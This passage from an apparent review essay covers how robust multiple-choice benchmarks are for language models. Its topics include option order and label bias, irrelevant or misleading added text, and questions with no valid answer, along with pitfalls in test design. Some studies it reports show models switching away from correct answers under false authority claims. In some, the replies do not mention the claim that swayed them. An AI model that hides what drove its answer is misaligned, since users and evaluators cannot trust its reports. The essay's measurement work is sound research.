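label effect = ½ × [s(first, D) − s(first, A) + s(last, D) − s(last, A)].

With scores of 80%, 70%, 72% and 78%, in the order of the table, moving the right option from first to last lowers the score by 8 points, and changing its label from A to D lowers it by 2. Labels that run from D to A are unusual, which might itself lower the score. If it does so equally in both versions with reversed labels, the loss cancels out in both formulas.

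*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) varied the options' labels and positions separately on an exam for Ukrainian judges. Replacing the Latin letter labels with Cyrillic letters or digits changed accuracy by at most 2.7 points for the three models tested.

Ovcharov also hid the questions and showed only the options, so the models often had to guess. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option about 9% of the time whether the labels were Latin letters, Cyrillic letters or digits, so the letter A can't be why it rarely picked that option. Its preference for the last option did depend on the labels. It picked that option 42% of the time with Latin letters, 48% with Cyrillic letters and 31% with digits.

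When Ovcharov placed the right option first, Sonnet 4.6 chose it 12% of the time, compared with 65% when it came last. If a model ignored the content of the options, its score at each position would equal how often it picks that position, so its four scores would add up to 100%. Sonnet 4.6's scores add up to 143%, so it recognised some right answers without the question, despite its strong preference for the last position. GPT-5.6's scores add up to 201% and differ by only 8.5 points between positions.

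### Early findings

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reported accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% when they reordered the options, according to the summary in *Bits or permutations?* (2026). They suggested that order matters when a model is unsure between its top two or three options. A tester who picks the most harmful order for each question separately will find a far larger gap than one who uses the same rotation throughout the exam.

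Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found that 20 models preferred particular letters. They traced this mainly to the letter tokens, which received extra probability regardless of the options' content. Position also had an effect that varied with the model and the task, as Ok, Park and Lee note in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026). If the letters are the main cause, new labels should change the preference. New labels hardly changed Sonnet 4.6's avoidance of the first position, but that is only one model, and a much newer one.

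In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) tested ten open models on MMLU with the options in their original order and in two shuffled orders. They calculated all-variants accuracy for the original order paired with each shuffle, then averaged the two results. This average was 6% to 27% lower, in relative terms, than each model's accuracy on the original order.

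These figures are drops in all-variants accuracy, not in ordinary accuracy as the paper's title suggests. All-variants accuracy falls whenever a lucky guess fails to repeat, even if ordinary accuracy stays the same. If a model knows some answers for certain and guesses among four options on the rest, the expected fall is (1 − a)/4, where a is its ordinary accuracy.

| Model | Original accuracy | Right both times | Actual fall | Fall expected from guessing |
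| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 80.3% | 75.3% | 5.0 points | 4.9 points |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 66.4% | 58.0% | 8.4 points | 8.4 points |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 54.7% | 39.8% | 14.9 points | 11.3 points |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 51.7% | 38.0% | 13.7 points | 12.1 points |

Guessing would account for about three-quarters or more of the fall in each of the ten models. A model that always chose A when unsure would show the same fall as one that guessed at random, so the fall does not measure position preference.

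Scores fell more in subjects that require problem solving, such as mathematics. Gemma 7B's score on these subjects fell from 38.9% to 22.2%, but guessing would account for 15.3 of those 16.7 points. Some of the rest may come from the loss of numerical order. Gupta and colleagues found that over 95% of MMLU questions list their options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Guides to test writing recommend this because a random order can make a question needlessly hard for weaker students.

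### How often answers change, and where they go

A model's overall preference for A depends both on how many answers change with the order and on where the changing answers go. Ok and colleagues separate the two. They put every question to 41 open models in every rotation and counted the questions on which the chosen option changed. They call this the flip rate, but it includes switches from one wrong option to another, so "changed-choice rate" is clearer here. Their formula is

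spread of all answers = changed-choice rate × spread of the changing answers,

where "spread" is the standard deviation of the shares that the positions receive.

The formula is exact because a model that chooses 25 in all four rotations of the apple question picks each position once, so only questions where the choice changes can make the position totals uneven. Suppose a model's choice changes on 20% of the questions, and 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its answers to those questions go to A, B, C and D. The spread of those answers is 0.112, and the overall spread is 20% of that, or 0.022. A model that changes its choice on 80% of the questions, with only a slight preference for A, can have the same overall spread even though its answers are much less stable.

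Choices changed less often where accuracy was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.95 across the models and 12 benchmarks. They changed mostly on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka had suspected. The placement gap averaged 16.7 points on benchmarks with at least three options. Ok and colleagues took the answers from the probabilities of the option letters, which may make the gap larger than it would be with written answers.

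### Factual questions and opinions

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared three sets of factual questions with three sets of opinion questions, including items from the World Values Survey. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families but don't give the model versions. They measured consistency as the share of a question's versions that received the most common answer.

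| Change | Factual questions | Opinion questions | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option order | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Option labels | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Paraphrase | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Spelling errors | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Kamal and colleagues conclude that option order causes the most instability. This conclusion depends on whether they compared the content of the answers or only the letters, which the paper doesn't make clear. It describes converting symbols back to the original options for relabelled questions, but mentions no such step for reordered ones.

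If they compared letters, a model that always chose the answer 25 would pick A, B, C and D over the four rotations and score 0.25, the lowest possible result. If they compared content, a model that always chose the first option would also score 0.25. A low score could therefore mean that the model's choices are perfectly stable or that they depend entirely on position.

The reordering figures are probably based at least partly on the letters chosen, not the content of the answers. If they were based on content, random guessing among four options would score about 0.53 over four versions and 0.44 over eight, so the 0.49 for factual questions would put these models close to guessing. Yet models from the same families score well above chance on MMLU. Until someone recomputes the reordering figures by content, they can't be compared with the others or used to compare facts with opinions. The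 remaining rows suggest that answers to opinion questions are slightly less stable than answers to factual ones.

Studies that tracked the content of the chosen option do find strong order effects on questions without a right answer. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) asked models which of two qualities a future update should improve. Swapping the order of the two qualities changed which one the model chose in 18.8% of cases for GPT-5.6-Terra and 46.2% for Claude Sonnet 5. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) gave 18 dilemmas to four recent Claude models at maximum reasoning effort. On three or four of the dilemmas, each model kept choosing the same position regardless of which option was there.

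### Longer options

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Generalization*, had GPT-4o lengthen options without adding anything that would help answer the question. "Berlin", for example, became "Berlin, known for its vibrant culture and historical landmarks". They lengthened either the right option or one wrong option. The MMLU scores were:

| Model | Original | Right option longer | One wrong option longer | Loss in the last case |
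| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.3% | 89.0% | 36.3% | 24.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.7% | 90.1% | 55.6% | 18.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.5% | 85.6% | 53.6% | 11.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.4% | 94.1% | 75.6% | 9.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.2% | 89.7% | 83.3% | 1.9 points |

The paper's summary reports that Qwen2.5 1.5B drops from 89 to 36, but both scores come from altered versions of the questions. Compared with the original version, the model lost 24 points, still the largest loss that a longer option caused. On ARC-Challenge, it lost 9.2 points and GPT-4o lost 1.0.

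With all three wrong options lengthened, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.8%, almost its original score, and Llama 3.1 70B rose from 78.8% to 82.4%. If the models simply preferred long options, this should have lowered their scores at least as much as lengthening one wrong option did. They may instead be drawn to whichever option stands out, which in this version is the short, correct one.

GPT-4o had the right answer when it lengthened the options, so its wording could have hinted at that answer. People checked 100 of the rewritten questions and found a problem in one. Hints might explain some of the gains, but they wouldn't explain why lengthening a wrong option lowers the score. None of the models wrote out its reasoning, so the results may not apply to current models that reason before answering.

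### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the right option in each of the four positions for all of MMLU. These are some of the placement gaps, in points:

| Model | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
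| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Written reasoning reduced the gap for most models. Model size helped less reliably, since Qwen3 235B had a larger gap than Qwen3 8B when answering directly. The gap was often larger outside English. Even with written reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, though DeepSeek-V4's was at most 3.4 points in the four other languages. Li and colleagues call models with an extended thinking stage "nearly immune", but they tested only two such models, both from DeepSeek.

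The placement gap can be small even if many individual answers change. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined individual answers from newer chatbots, including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model answered 1,700 graduate-level and legal questions with the options in eight orders, and also eight times with the options in their original order. Each label moved with its option, so the test measures position preference but not label preference.

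The six chatbots' accuracy varied by only 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points across the eight option orders. However, GPT-6.1-sol failed at least once on 11% of the questions it had first answered correctly, and GLM-5.3-Flash failed on 48%. Most of these failures were due to sampling noise. GLM-5.3-Flash failed on 42% even when the order stayed the same, and reordering the options made the six chatbots change their choices only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than repeating the same order did.

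Models that assign a probability to each option instead of writing an answer behaved differently. Song and colleagues tested twelve that imitate Jev, a commercial model of this kind. When each question was asked eight times with the options in the same order, the models chose the same option every time on 92 to 100% of the questions. When the order changed, they answered incorrectly at least once on 23 to 64% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Repeating a question unchanged can therefore miss errors that reordering its options reveals.

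Option order therefore has little effect on the overall accuracy of current chatbots in English. This may be partly because the exams have become easy for them. In *Bits or permutations?*, Tamba tried every order on four commercial models and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, few questions are hard enough for the model that position decides its answer. Sonnet 4.6's choices with the question hidden suggest that a model can still have a strong preference, which affects its answers when it has to guess.

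### Mistakes when permuting options

Reordering can break options that refer to other options. For example, a question might ask which numbers are even and offer "A 2, B 4, C 5, D Both A and B". After one rotation, "Both A and B" becomes option A and refers to itself. The tester should write "Both 2 and 4" or leave the question out. "None of the above" also stops making sense in first place, because there is nothing above it. In LEXam, a set of law exams, options such as "i and iii" refer to statements in the stem. Those are safe to reorder, but replacing the labels A to D with Roman numerals would make them confusing.

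Another mistake is to shuffle the options but keep the old answer key. With four options, any model will then score about 25% on average. If the options are reversed instead, a perfect model will score zero. When a strong model suddenly falls to chance, the key is therefore the first thing to check.

Worked examples in the prompt can also cause a preference, especially if one letter is correct more often than the others. In Li and colleagues' test, adding five examples raised Qwen3 1.7B's placement gap for direct answers from 15.3 to 56.9 points. The tester should balance the letters of the correct answers in the examples and use the same examples for every option order.

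Testing one new order is not enough to show how much the order of the options affects a model's answers. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 right answers and gained 62, so its accuracy barely changed. Over all eight orders, it failed on 135 questions that it had first answered correctly. A reversal also can't reveal that a model favours A and D equally over B and C, because it only swaps A with D and B with C. Four rotations can reveal this, but they disturb the numerical order of the options, which a reversal keeps.

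## Adding irrelevant or misleading text

A tester can also leave the question and its options alone and put other text around them. Chatbots meet such text constantly, because people paste in whole emails and search tools return pages that don't help. The right response depends on what the added text says:

| Added text | Example for the apple question | Right response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bears on nothing | A page about the history of lighthouses | A (25) |
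| On topic but irrelevant | Three of the apples are green, and the shop also sells pears | A (25) |
| Asserts something false | A maths teacher chose option B | Weigh the claim against the sum |

Keeping the same answer is clearly right only for the first two kinds of added text. A claim about the answer is evidence, even if the tester knows it is false, so changing the answer may be reasonable when the model is uncertain.

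### Text that means nothing

Zhang and colleagues used meaningless text. They generated 10,000 strings of three to eight random letters, such as "dhnypju", leaving out any that were too common in English. They combined the strings into ten texts of 10,000 tokens each and put each text before the question as a separate message.

The experiment used 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA. Eight models, with reasoning switched off or set as low as possible, answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it.

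The table gives the results for MMLU-Pro in percentage points. Instability counts both gains and losses, while worst-tail degradation covers only the tenth of questions with the largest losses. Both measures subtract the noise floor.

| Model | Original accuracy | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
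| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9% | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.4% | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7% | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

Average accuracy hardly changes for most of the models because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Judging by the figures, GPT-5.5's gains added roughly 1.4 points and its losses subtracted 1.1. Mistral Large 3 lost about 6 points on some questions and gained more than 2 on others. Accuracy barely changed on most questions. The most improved tenth of questions and the most degraded tenth together accounted for 88% of the total absolute change.

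Average accuracy isn't always stable, though. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 on SimpleQA.

Correcting for noise matters most for the steadiest models. GPT-5.5's measured instability was 4.6 points, but sampling alone would have produced 2.2 points, its noise floor. On GPQA, GPT-OSS-120B's measured instability was 6.6 points and its noise floor was 5.3, a difference within the margin of error. On MMLU-Pro, Mistral Large 3's noise floor was 1.8 points, lower than GPT-5.5's, so a tester who only repeated the original questions would have judged Mistral steadier.

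Instability may understate the effect, because Zhang and colleagues average a question's results over the ten texts before taking the absolute change. If five texts help on a question and five hurt equally, the question counts as unchanged.

### Which questions change

The affected questions barely overlap between models. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. If you take the tenth of questions hit worst in each of two models, the overlap works out at about 8 questions out of 50, when chance would give 5. Noise can't explain this, because each model's own changes were fairly repeatable. When Zhang and colleagues split each model's runs in half, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73. A tester therefore can't find the fragile questions with one model and use them to judge another.

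Badly worded questions didn't cause GPT-5.4's changes either. Three models flagged questions that were ambiguous or lacked necessary information, and the number of flags didn't predict the direction or size of the changes.

GPT-5.4's uncertainty about a question modestly predicted how much added text changed its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues measured uncertainty as s(1 − s), where s is the chance of a right answer without added text. The correlation was 0.66 when they calculated both quantities from the same runs, where the same random variation affected both, and 0.21 when they used separate runs. With this much noise, even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only about 0.43. Uncertainty barely predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall.

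When asked for 22 / 2 + 9, GPT-5.4 started with 19 both with and without the added text. Without the text, it correctly calculated 11 + 9 as 20 in its explanation and switched to the right option, but with the text it wrote that 11 + 9 is 19. On a question that asked for a vowel without a vertical axis of symmetry, the model chose Z without the meaningless text and the correct answer, E, with it. Among the MMLU-Pro questions where GPT-5.4 became much worse, a model that labelled the errors attributed 62% of them to calculation.

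### Type and length of the added text

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-5.4 with random tokens, random web pages and a conversation in which the model had answered 20 other questions from the same exam. All of them caused instability, and the conversation caused the most, perhaps because it looks most like the task. The made-up words harmed the worst-hit tenth most on MMLU-Pro but least on SimpleQA. Changes under different types of text had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro, so a model tends to do worse on some of the same questions whichever type is added.

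Adding even ten tokens, on average only three or four made-up words, had an effect. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing up to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. The affected questions also changed with the length of the addition. For GPT-5.4, the correlation between changes at 10 and 100 tokens was 0.59, but between 10 and 10,000 tokens it was 0.08. Testing short additions therefore reveals little about which questions a long document will affect.

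Chat training can make a model more accurate but less steady. In a separate test on MMLU, the chat version of Gemma 4 12B scored 78.5%, up from 58.5% before chat training, but its worst-tail degradation rose from 24.5 to 40.7 points. Qwen3.5 9B showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. These figures are calculated from the probabilities of the option letters, without noise correction, so they aren't comparable with those in the table above.

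### Text on the same topic

In Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, the same questions appear with a random document, a random chat history or a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. These are some of the GPQA scores:

| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Random chat | On-topic passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
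| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.6% | 76.5% | 76.7% | 76.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.2% | 75.3% | 65.9% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.0% | 51.6% | 64.3% | 60.3% |

All the additions lowered accuracy, but the on-topic passage didn't consistently lower it the most. The losses were larger than most of those Zhang and colleagues found on GPQA. It isn't clear why, because the two studies used mostly different models and different text. This part of GPQA has only about 200 questions, so gaps of two or three points mean little.

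On-topic text did far more harm on BBQ, a test of whether models rely on social stereotypes. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-R1 from 93.0% to 33.7%, while random text lowered their scores by at most 10 points. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a failure of the models' safety training. I am less sure, because the right answer to many BBQ questions is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a passage about the same people may seem to supply the missing information. Lee and colleagues removed passages that helped to solve a question, but a passage can also make a different answer reasonable.

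Their headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, also needs careful interpretation. It is based on a small DeepSeek model's harmonic mean over 11 tasks, which a single score near zero can pull down. The model's score on one tool-use task fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. Its ordinary average fell from 48.5% to 26.8%, a relative loss of 45%, and its GPQA score fell only from 30.0% to 27.4%.

Added text lowers accuracy much more when researchers search for text that causes errors. *Adaptive Distraction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average performance drop of over 45% on four benchmarks after adding coherent but irrelevant text, without changing the original question or answer. An earlier version of the work, *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives results for individual models, all from 2024 or earlier. On MMLU, GPT-4o fell from 87.0% to 55.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from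 87.7% to 64.5%. On OpenbookQA, GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 37.5%.

These are worst cases, because the search kept additions that made a model fail. On one sample, the average score of seven models fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when the researchers only made the questions longer, and to 77.4% when a model wrote a distraction without any search. With the search, it fell to 32.3%. A user who rambles will lower scores by an amount closer to the drops seen without the search.

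(The text of *Breaking Focus* gives Claude's loss in this comparison as 49.5 points, but 49.5% is the score it had left. The loss was 38 points.)

Unlike with meaningless text, the models tended to be vulnerable on the same questions. For about 82% of questions, two models either both failed after the search or both still answered correctly, compared with roughly half by chance. Some questions may lead many models to the same misreading. Or some additions may have changed what the question meant. Huang and colleagues used a language model to check for this, but it may have missed the same subtleties as the models being tested.

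### Claims that someone chose a wrong option

Suppose that a prompt adds "A source that is correct 90% of the time chose option B." How far this should move a model follows from Bayes' rule. If the source's mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options, then

new odds of B against A = old odds × r(n − 1)/(1 − r),

where r is the source's reliability and n is the number of options. With ten options, the multiplier is 81 for a source that is right 90% of the time, 9 for 50% and 2.25 for 20%. A model that thinks A is 50 times as likely as B should therefore switch to B on the word of the 90% source. On the apple question the multiplier is 27, but a model that has done the sum should be surer of 25 than that.

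Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested such claims on 1,000 English questions from MMLU-Pro and 4,000 from a version of the exam in four Indian languages. They picked one wrong option for each question and used it in every false claim. The table shows how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to that option:

| Claimed source | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3 32B |
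| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject expert | 37.0% | 66.0% | 17.0% | 37.0% |
| Most people | 12.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 20.4% |
| Student | 5.4% | 14.5% | 7.4% | 34.7% |
| Another AI assistant | 1.3% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 18.1% |
| Right 20% of the time | 2.6% | 1.3% | 7.4% | 27.3% |
| Right 50% of the time | 2.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% | 28.2% |
| Right 90% of the time | 20.3% | 58.6% | 9.6% | 25.9% |

Across all four models, the expert claim changed 41.1% of the right answers and the majority claim changed 12.5%. The figure for the student claim isn't strictly comparable, because the added text said the student "guessed" an answer, while the expert and the majority "chose" one.

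GPT-5.4 responded in nearly the same way to a source that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 20% of the time. Gemma followed the more accurate source far more often, as it should. So although GPT-5.4 looks the most robust, it isn't obvious that it behaved better than Gemma. Its original accuracy was only 46%, so on many questions there was little reason to prefer its own answer to a good source's.

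The controls make the same point. Accuracy was 49.9% with a neutral filler sentence, 30.0% when the expert was wrong and 84.9% when the expert was right. From these figures, following the models' habits pays off if such experts are right more than about 36% of the time:

(49.9 − 30.0) ÷ (84.9 − 30.0) = 0.36.

Most real experts would meet that standard, although their mistakes would tend to be more plausible than a randomly chosen option. Ravikiran and Vohra say their results don't show whether deferring was irrational.

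The 41.1% is also a poor guide to results in English, because four-fifths of the questions were in other languages. Across the first four sources in the table, Claude switched on an average of 3.8% of the English questions it had answered correctly, but on 20 to 24% of those in Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. The questions weren't translations of one another, so language may not be the reason for the difference.

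### False medical statements

Added text can also give a false reason for choosing a wrong answer. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) added invented medical facts, such as a false treatment threshold or an exception to a rule, to 10,932 questions. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models changed 51.5% of their originally correct answers, in most cases to the option that the false statement supported.

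The models abandoned 69.5% of their right answers when the statement seemed to come from an authority such as a guideline, 65.2% when it had no source, and 18.5% when it seemed to come from a patient.

A model can reasonably give more weight to a guideline than to a patient's theory. The unattributed statements are harder to judge, because the facts in an exam question are normally true, and a student who doubted them would do badly. If someone adds "Customers returned 5 apples" to the apple question, 30 becomes the right answer. A tester has to make sure the added statement is a false claim about the world and doesn't become another fact of the case.

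Zhou and colleagues had clinicians and clinical researchers check whether the original answer was still correct for 89 of their questions, and 84.3% passed. Even if the models had changed their answer on every question that failed, that would explain only about 16 of the 51.5 points.

In another version, every option came with a supporting statement, true for the right option and false for the others. Average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without any statements. The models still switched away from 18.7% of their right answers, which lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but they gained nearly all of that back by correcting answers they had first got wrong.

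Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared the invented facts with a bare claim that the same wrong option was correct. They used 8,627 of the questions. The bare claim worked better on all three models:

| Model | Chose the wrong option after an invented fact | Chose it after a bare claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B (distilled) | 63% | 73% |
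| GPT-OSS-120B | 43% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% |

One possible reason is that a model can check an invented fact against its medical knowledge, while a bare claim contains nothing to check. Bare claims from patients raised how often GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by only 4 points, compared with 71 for claims from an authority.

Readers often can't tell from the reply that this has happened. On a subset of 1,153 questions, 73 to 93% of the visible replies, depending on the model, didn't mention the bare claim, but most of those replies still gave the option it named.

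### How tests with added text go wrong

Added text can give away the answer. For example, "The shop sold 15 apples that day" looks like background, but it gives the result of half the calculation. The true statements in the all-options version of *MedMisBench* are obvious hints, and a random web page or an earlier exam question can contain a hint by accident. To check for hints, the tester can hide the question and show a model only the options, with and without the added text. If the text raises the score, it probably contains a hint. People should also read a sample of the questions with their added text, because a hint may only help when the question is visible.

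Long additions can push the question out of the prompt. Every model can take in a limited number of tokens, and some software cuts off whatever doesn't fit. If it cuts the end, a question that follows the added text is lost, and accuracy falls to chance. If it cuts the beginning, the model receives less of the added text than the tester thinks and may seem more robust than it is. Token counts also differ between models. Zhang and colleagues measured length with GPT-OSS-120B's tokenizer, and another tokenizer may split the same made-up words into more tokens. Counting tokens with each model's own tokenizer and leaving room for the reply is safest.

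Running each version of a question only once can make a harmless addition look very harmful. Each question's score can then change only by −100, 0 or +100 points, so worst-tail degradation reaches 100 points as soon as a tenth of the questions go from right to wrong, even by chance. Ravikiran and Vohra collected one reply per prompt and didn't report how often the filler sentence alone moved a model to the same wrong option. The gap between the expert and the majority is too large for this to matter much, but Claude's 1.3% for another AI assistant may be only noise.

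## Questions with contradictory facts or no correct answer

A model should still answer 25 when someone misspells or pads the apple question. If the question contradicts itself, or none of the options is right, the model should report the problem instead of choosing an option. Testing whether it does this requires different questions and different scoring.

### How to build a defective question

The tester starts with questions that have passed an audit, so that the only fault is the one they put in.

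| Change | The apple question afterwards | A good response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the correct option | A 30, B 35, C 15 | None is right, because 25 remain |
| Add a second correct option | A 25, B 30, C 35, D 5 × 5 | A and D are both right |
| Contradict a stated fact | A shop opens with 40 apples. It sells 10 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon. It opened with 50. | 25 or 35, depending on which figure is right |
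| Contradict something that follows from the facts | It sells 10 in the morning and 5 in the afternoon, 20 in all. | The sales add up to 15, not 20 |
| Delete a needed fact | It sells 10 in the morning and some in the afternoon. | 30 minus the afternoon's sales. How many did it sell? |

Any of these changes can leave the question answerable. For example, after the tester removes the correct option, another one may still be right. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,237 maths questions in MMLU-Pro and found 72 where a remaining option could also be correct. One asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. The answer key is "1:04", but "15:60" is also on the list. Kim and Jung dropped these 72 questions and another 47 whose answer key looked wrong, since removing a wrongly keyed option can leave the true answer in place. Without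 these 119 questions, the share on which GPT-5 chose a remaining option fell from 17.5% to 11.6%.

A model may be able to recover a deleted fact from the options. If the shop sold some apples in the afternoon, fewer than 30 remain, which rules out 30 and 35 but leaves 25 and 15. If 15 were not an option, the model could work out that the answer must be 25.

A contradiction can turn into a later event. "The shop has 50 apples", placed after the sales, could mean that a delivery arrived.

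*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to delete facts on a large scale. The model writes out the solution to a problem as a graph that links each fact to the steps that use it, which shows the facts the answer depends on. It then alters one of those facts and rewrites the problem so that it still reads naturally. A second check by a language model discards problems that still have an answer. This check agreed with human experts on 93% of 556 problems, so a tester who relies on it alone can expect some sound questions among the defective ones.

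### What to count

A model can respond to a defective question in three basic ways: name the defect, answer with a warning ("30 is the closest, but I get 25"), or answer without mentioning the defect. False alarms, in which the model calls a sound question faulty, are a fourth outcome to count.

The tester can only measure false alarms by including sound questions under the same instructions. Without them, a model that flags every question as defective gets a perfect score. Even a fairly low false-alarm rate matters when most questions are sound. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are defective, and a model flags 90% of those but also 10% of the sound ones. It then flags 45 defective questions and 95 sound ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings are false.

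Tong and colleagues divide the responses more finely, for problems that lack a needed fact:

| Response | Example | Their score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for the missing fact | How many did it sell in the afternoon? | 1.0 |
| Gives a conditional answer | 30 minus the afternoon's sales | 0.6 |
| Declines to answer | The question doesn't give enough information | 0.3 |
| States an assumption | Assuming it sold 5, the answer is 25 | −0.3 |
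| Invents the fact silently | 25 | −1.0 |

The order is debatable. Many users would prefer "assuming it sold 5" to a refusal, since they can correct the assumption. Publishing the five counts is better than publishing only an average score, because readers can then apply their own weights.

A model also has to refuse for the right reason. *Soohak* (2026), a collection of research-level maths problems, includes some that its editors had rejected as flawed, and it counts a refusal as correct only if the model addresses the mathematical flaw. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) has a separate category for complaints about a question that is faulty, but not in the way the model claims. For example, a model that objects to the contradictory apple question because the question doesn't give the variety of apple has not found the contradiction.

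### Early tests with no correct option

Góral and Wiśnios (2024), in *When All Options Are Wrong*, gave models simple additions and 400 MMLU questions with two options, both wrong. They counted a response as successful if the model said that neither option was right, gave the unlisted correct answer or declined to choose. For comparison, they also asked questions with one right and one wrong option. These are results for the additions:

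| Model | One option right | Both wrong, no hint | Both wrong, told the answer may be missing | Both wrong, told to choose exactly one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 82.2% | 6.7% | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.4% | 8.7% | 21.7% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 14.0% | 88.1% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.6% | 13.0% | 24.8% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.6% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 88.8% |

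Llama 3.1 405B was the only model that often detected the problem without a hint. Oddly, it did even better when told to choose exactly one option, perhaps because the instruction increased its focus on the options.

*Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) repeated the test with more models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 0.1% of the additions without a hint and 99% with one. It could plainly add the numbers, so inability to add does not explain its silence without the hint. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before answering, succeeded on 42% without a hint and 39% with one.

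The group suspects that training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant can make it less critical. Without a hint, Qwen2-Math-7B succeeded on 99% of the additions before such training and 16% after it. But the scoring favours the raw model, which will succeed if it ignores the instruction "Respond solely with A or B" and simply writes out the correct sum, even without detecting any problem with the options. Later training also did not always lower the score. DeepSeekMath-7B went from 92% to 12% after training to follow instructions, then to 100% after further training on human preferences.

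People often miss such questions too. Góral and Wiśnios gave 50 volunteers 30 additions, three of which had no correct option, and let them type their answers. They report that the volunteers noticed an average of 2.02 of the three and that 14 people noticed none. (These figures don't fit together. The paper also says that 15 people missed exactly one, and in that case the average can't be above 1.86.)

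### Newer models with the option to abstain

Kim and Jung let the models answer "ABSTAIN". They also looked separately at the questions that a model had answered correctly in all three runs before they removed the right option. A lack of knowledge can hardly explain why a model chose a wrong option on these questions.

The prompt said that a correct answer would earn 4 points, a wrong one would lose 1 and abstaining would score 0. One version added nothing about when to abstain, another told the model to abstain if unsure, and the third told it to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The table shows how often the models still chose a wrong option on questions they had solved:

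| Model | Scoring rule only | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if none is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5% | 21.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | Not tested | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 19.4% |

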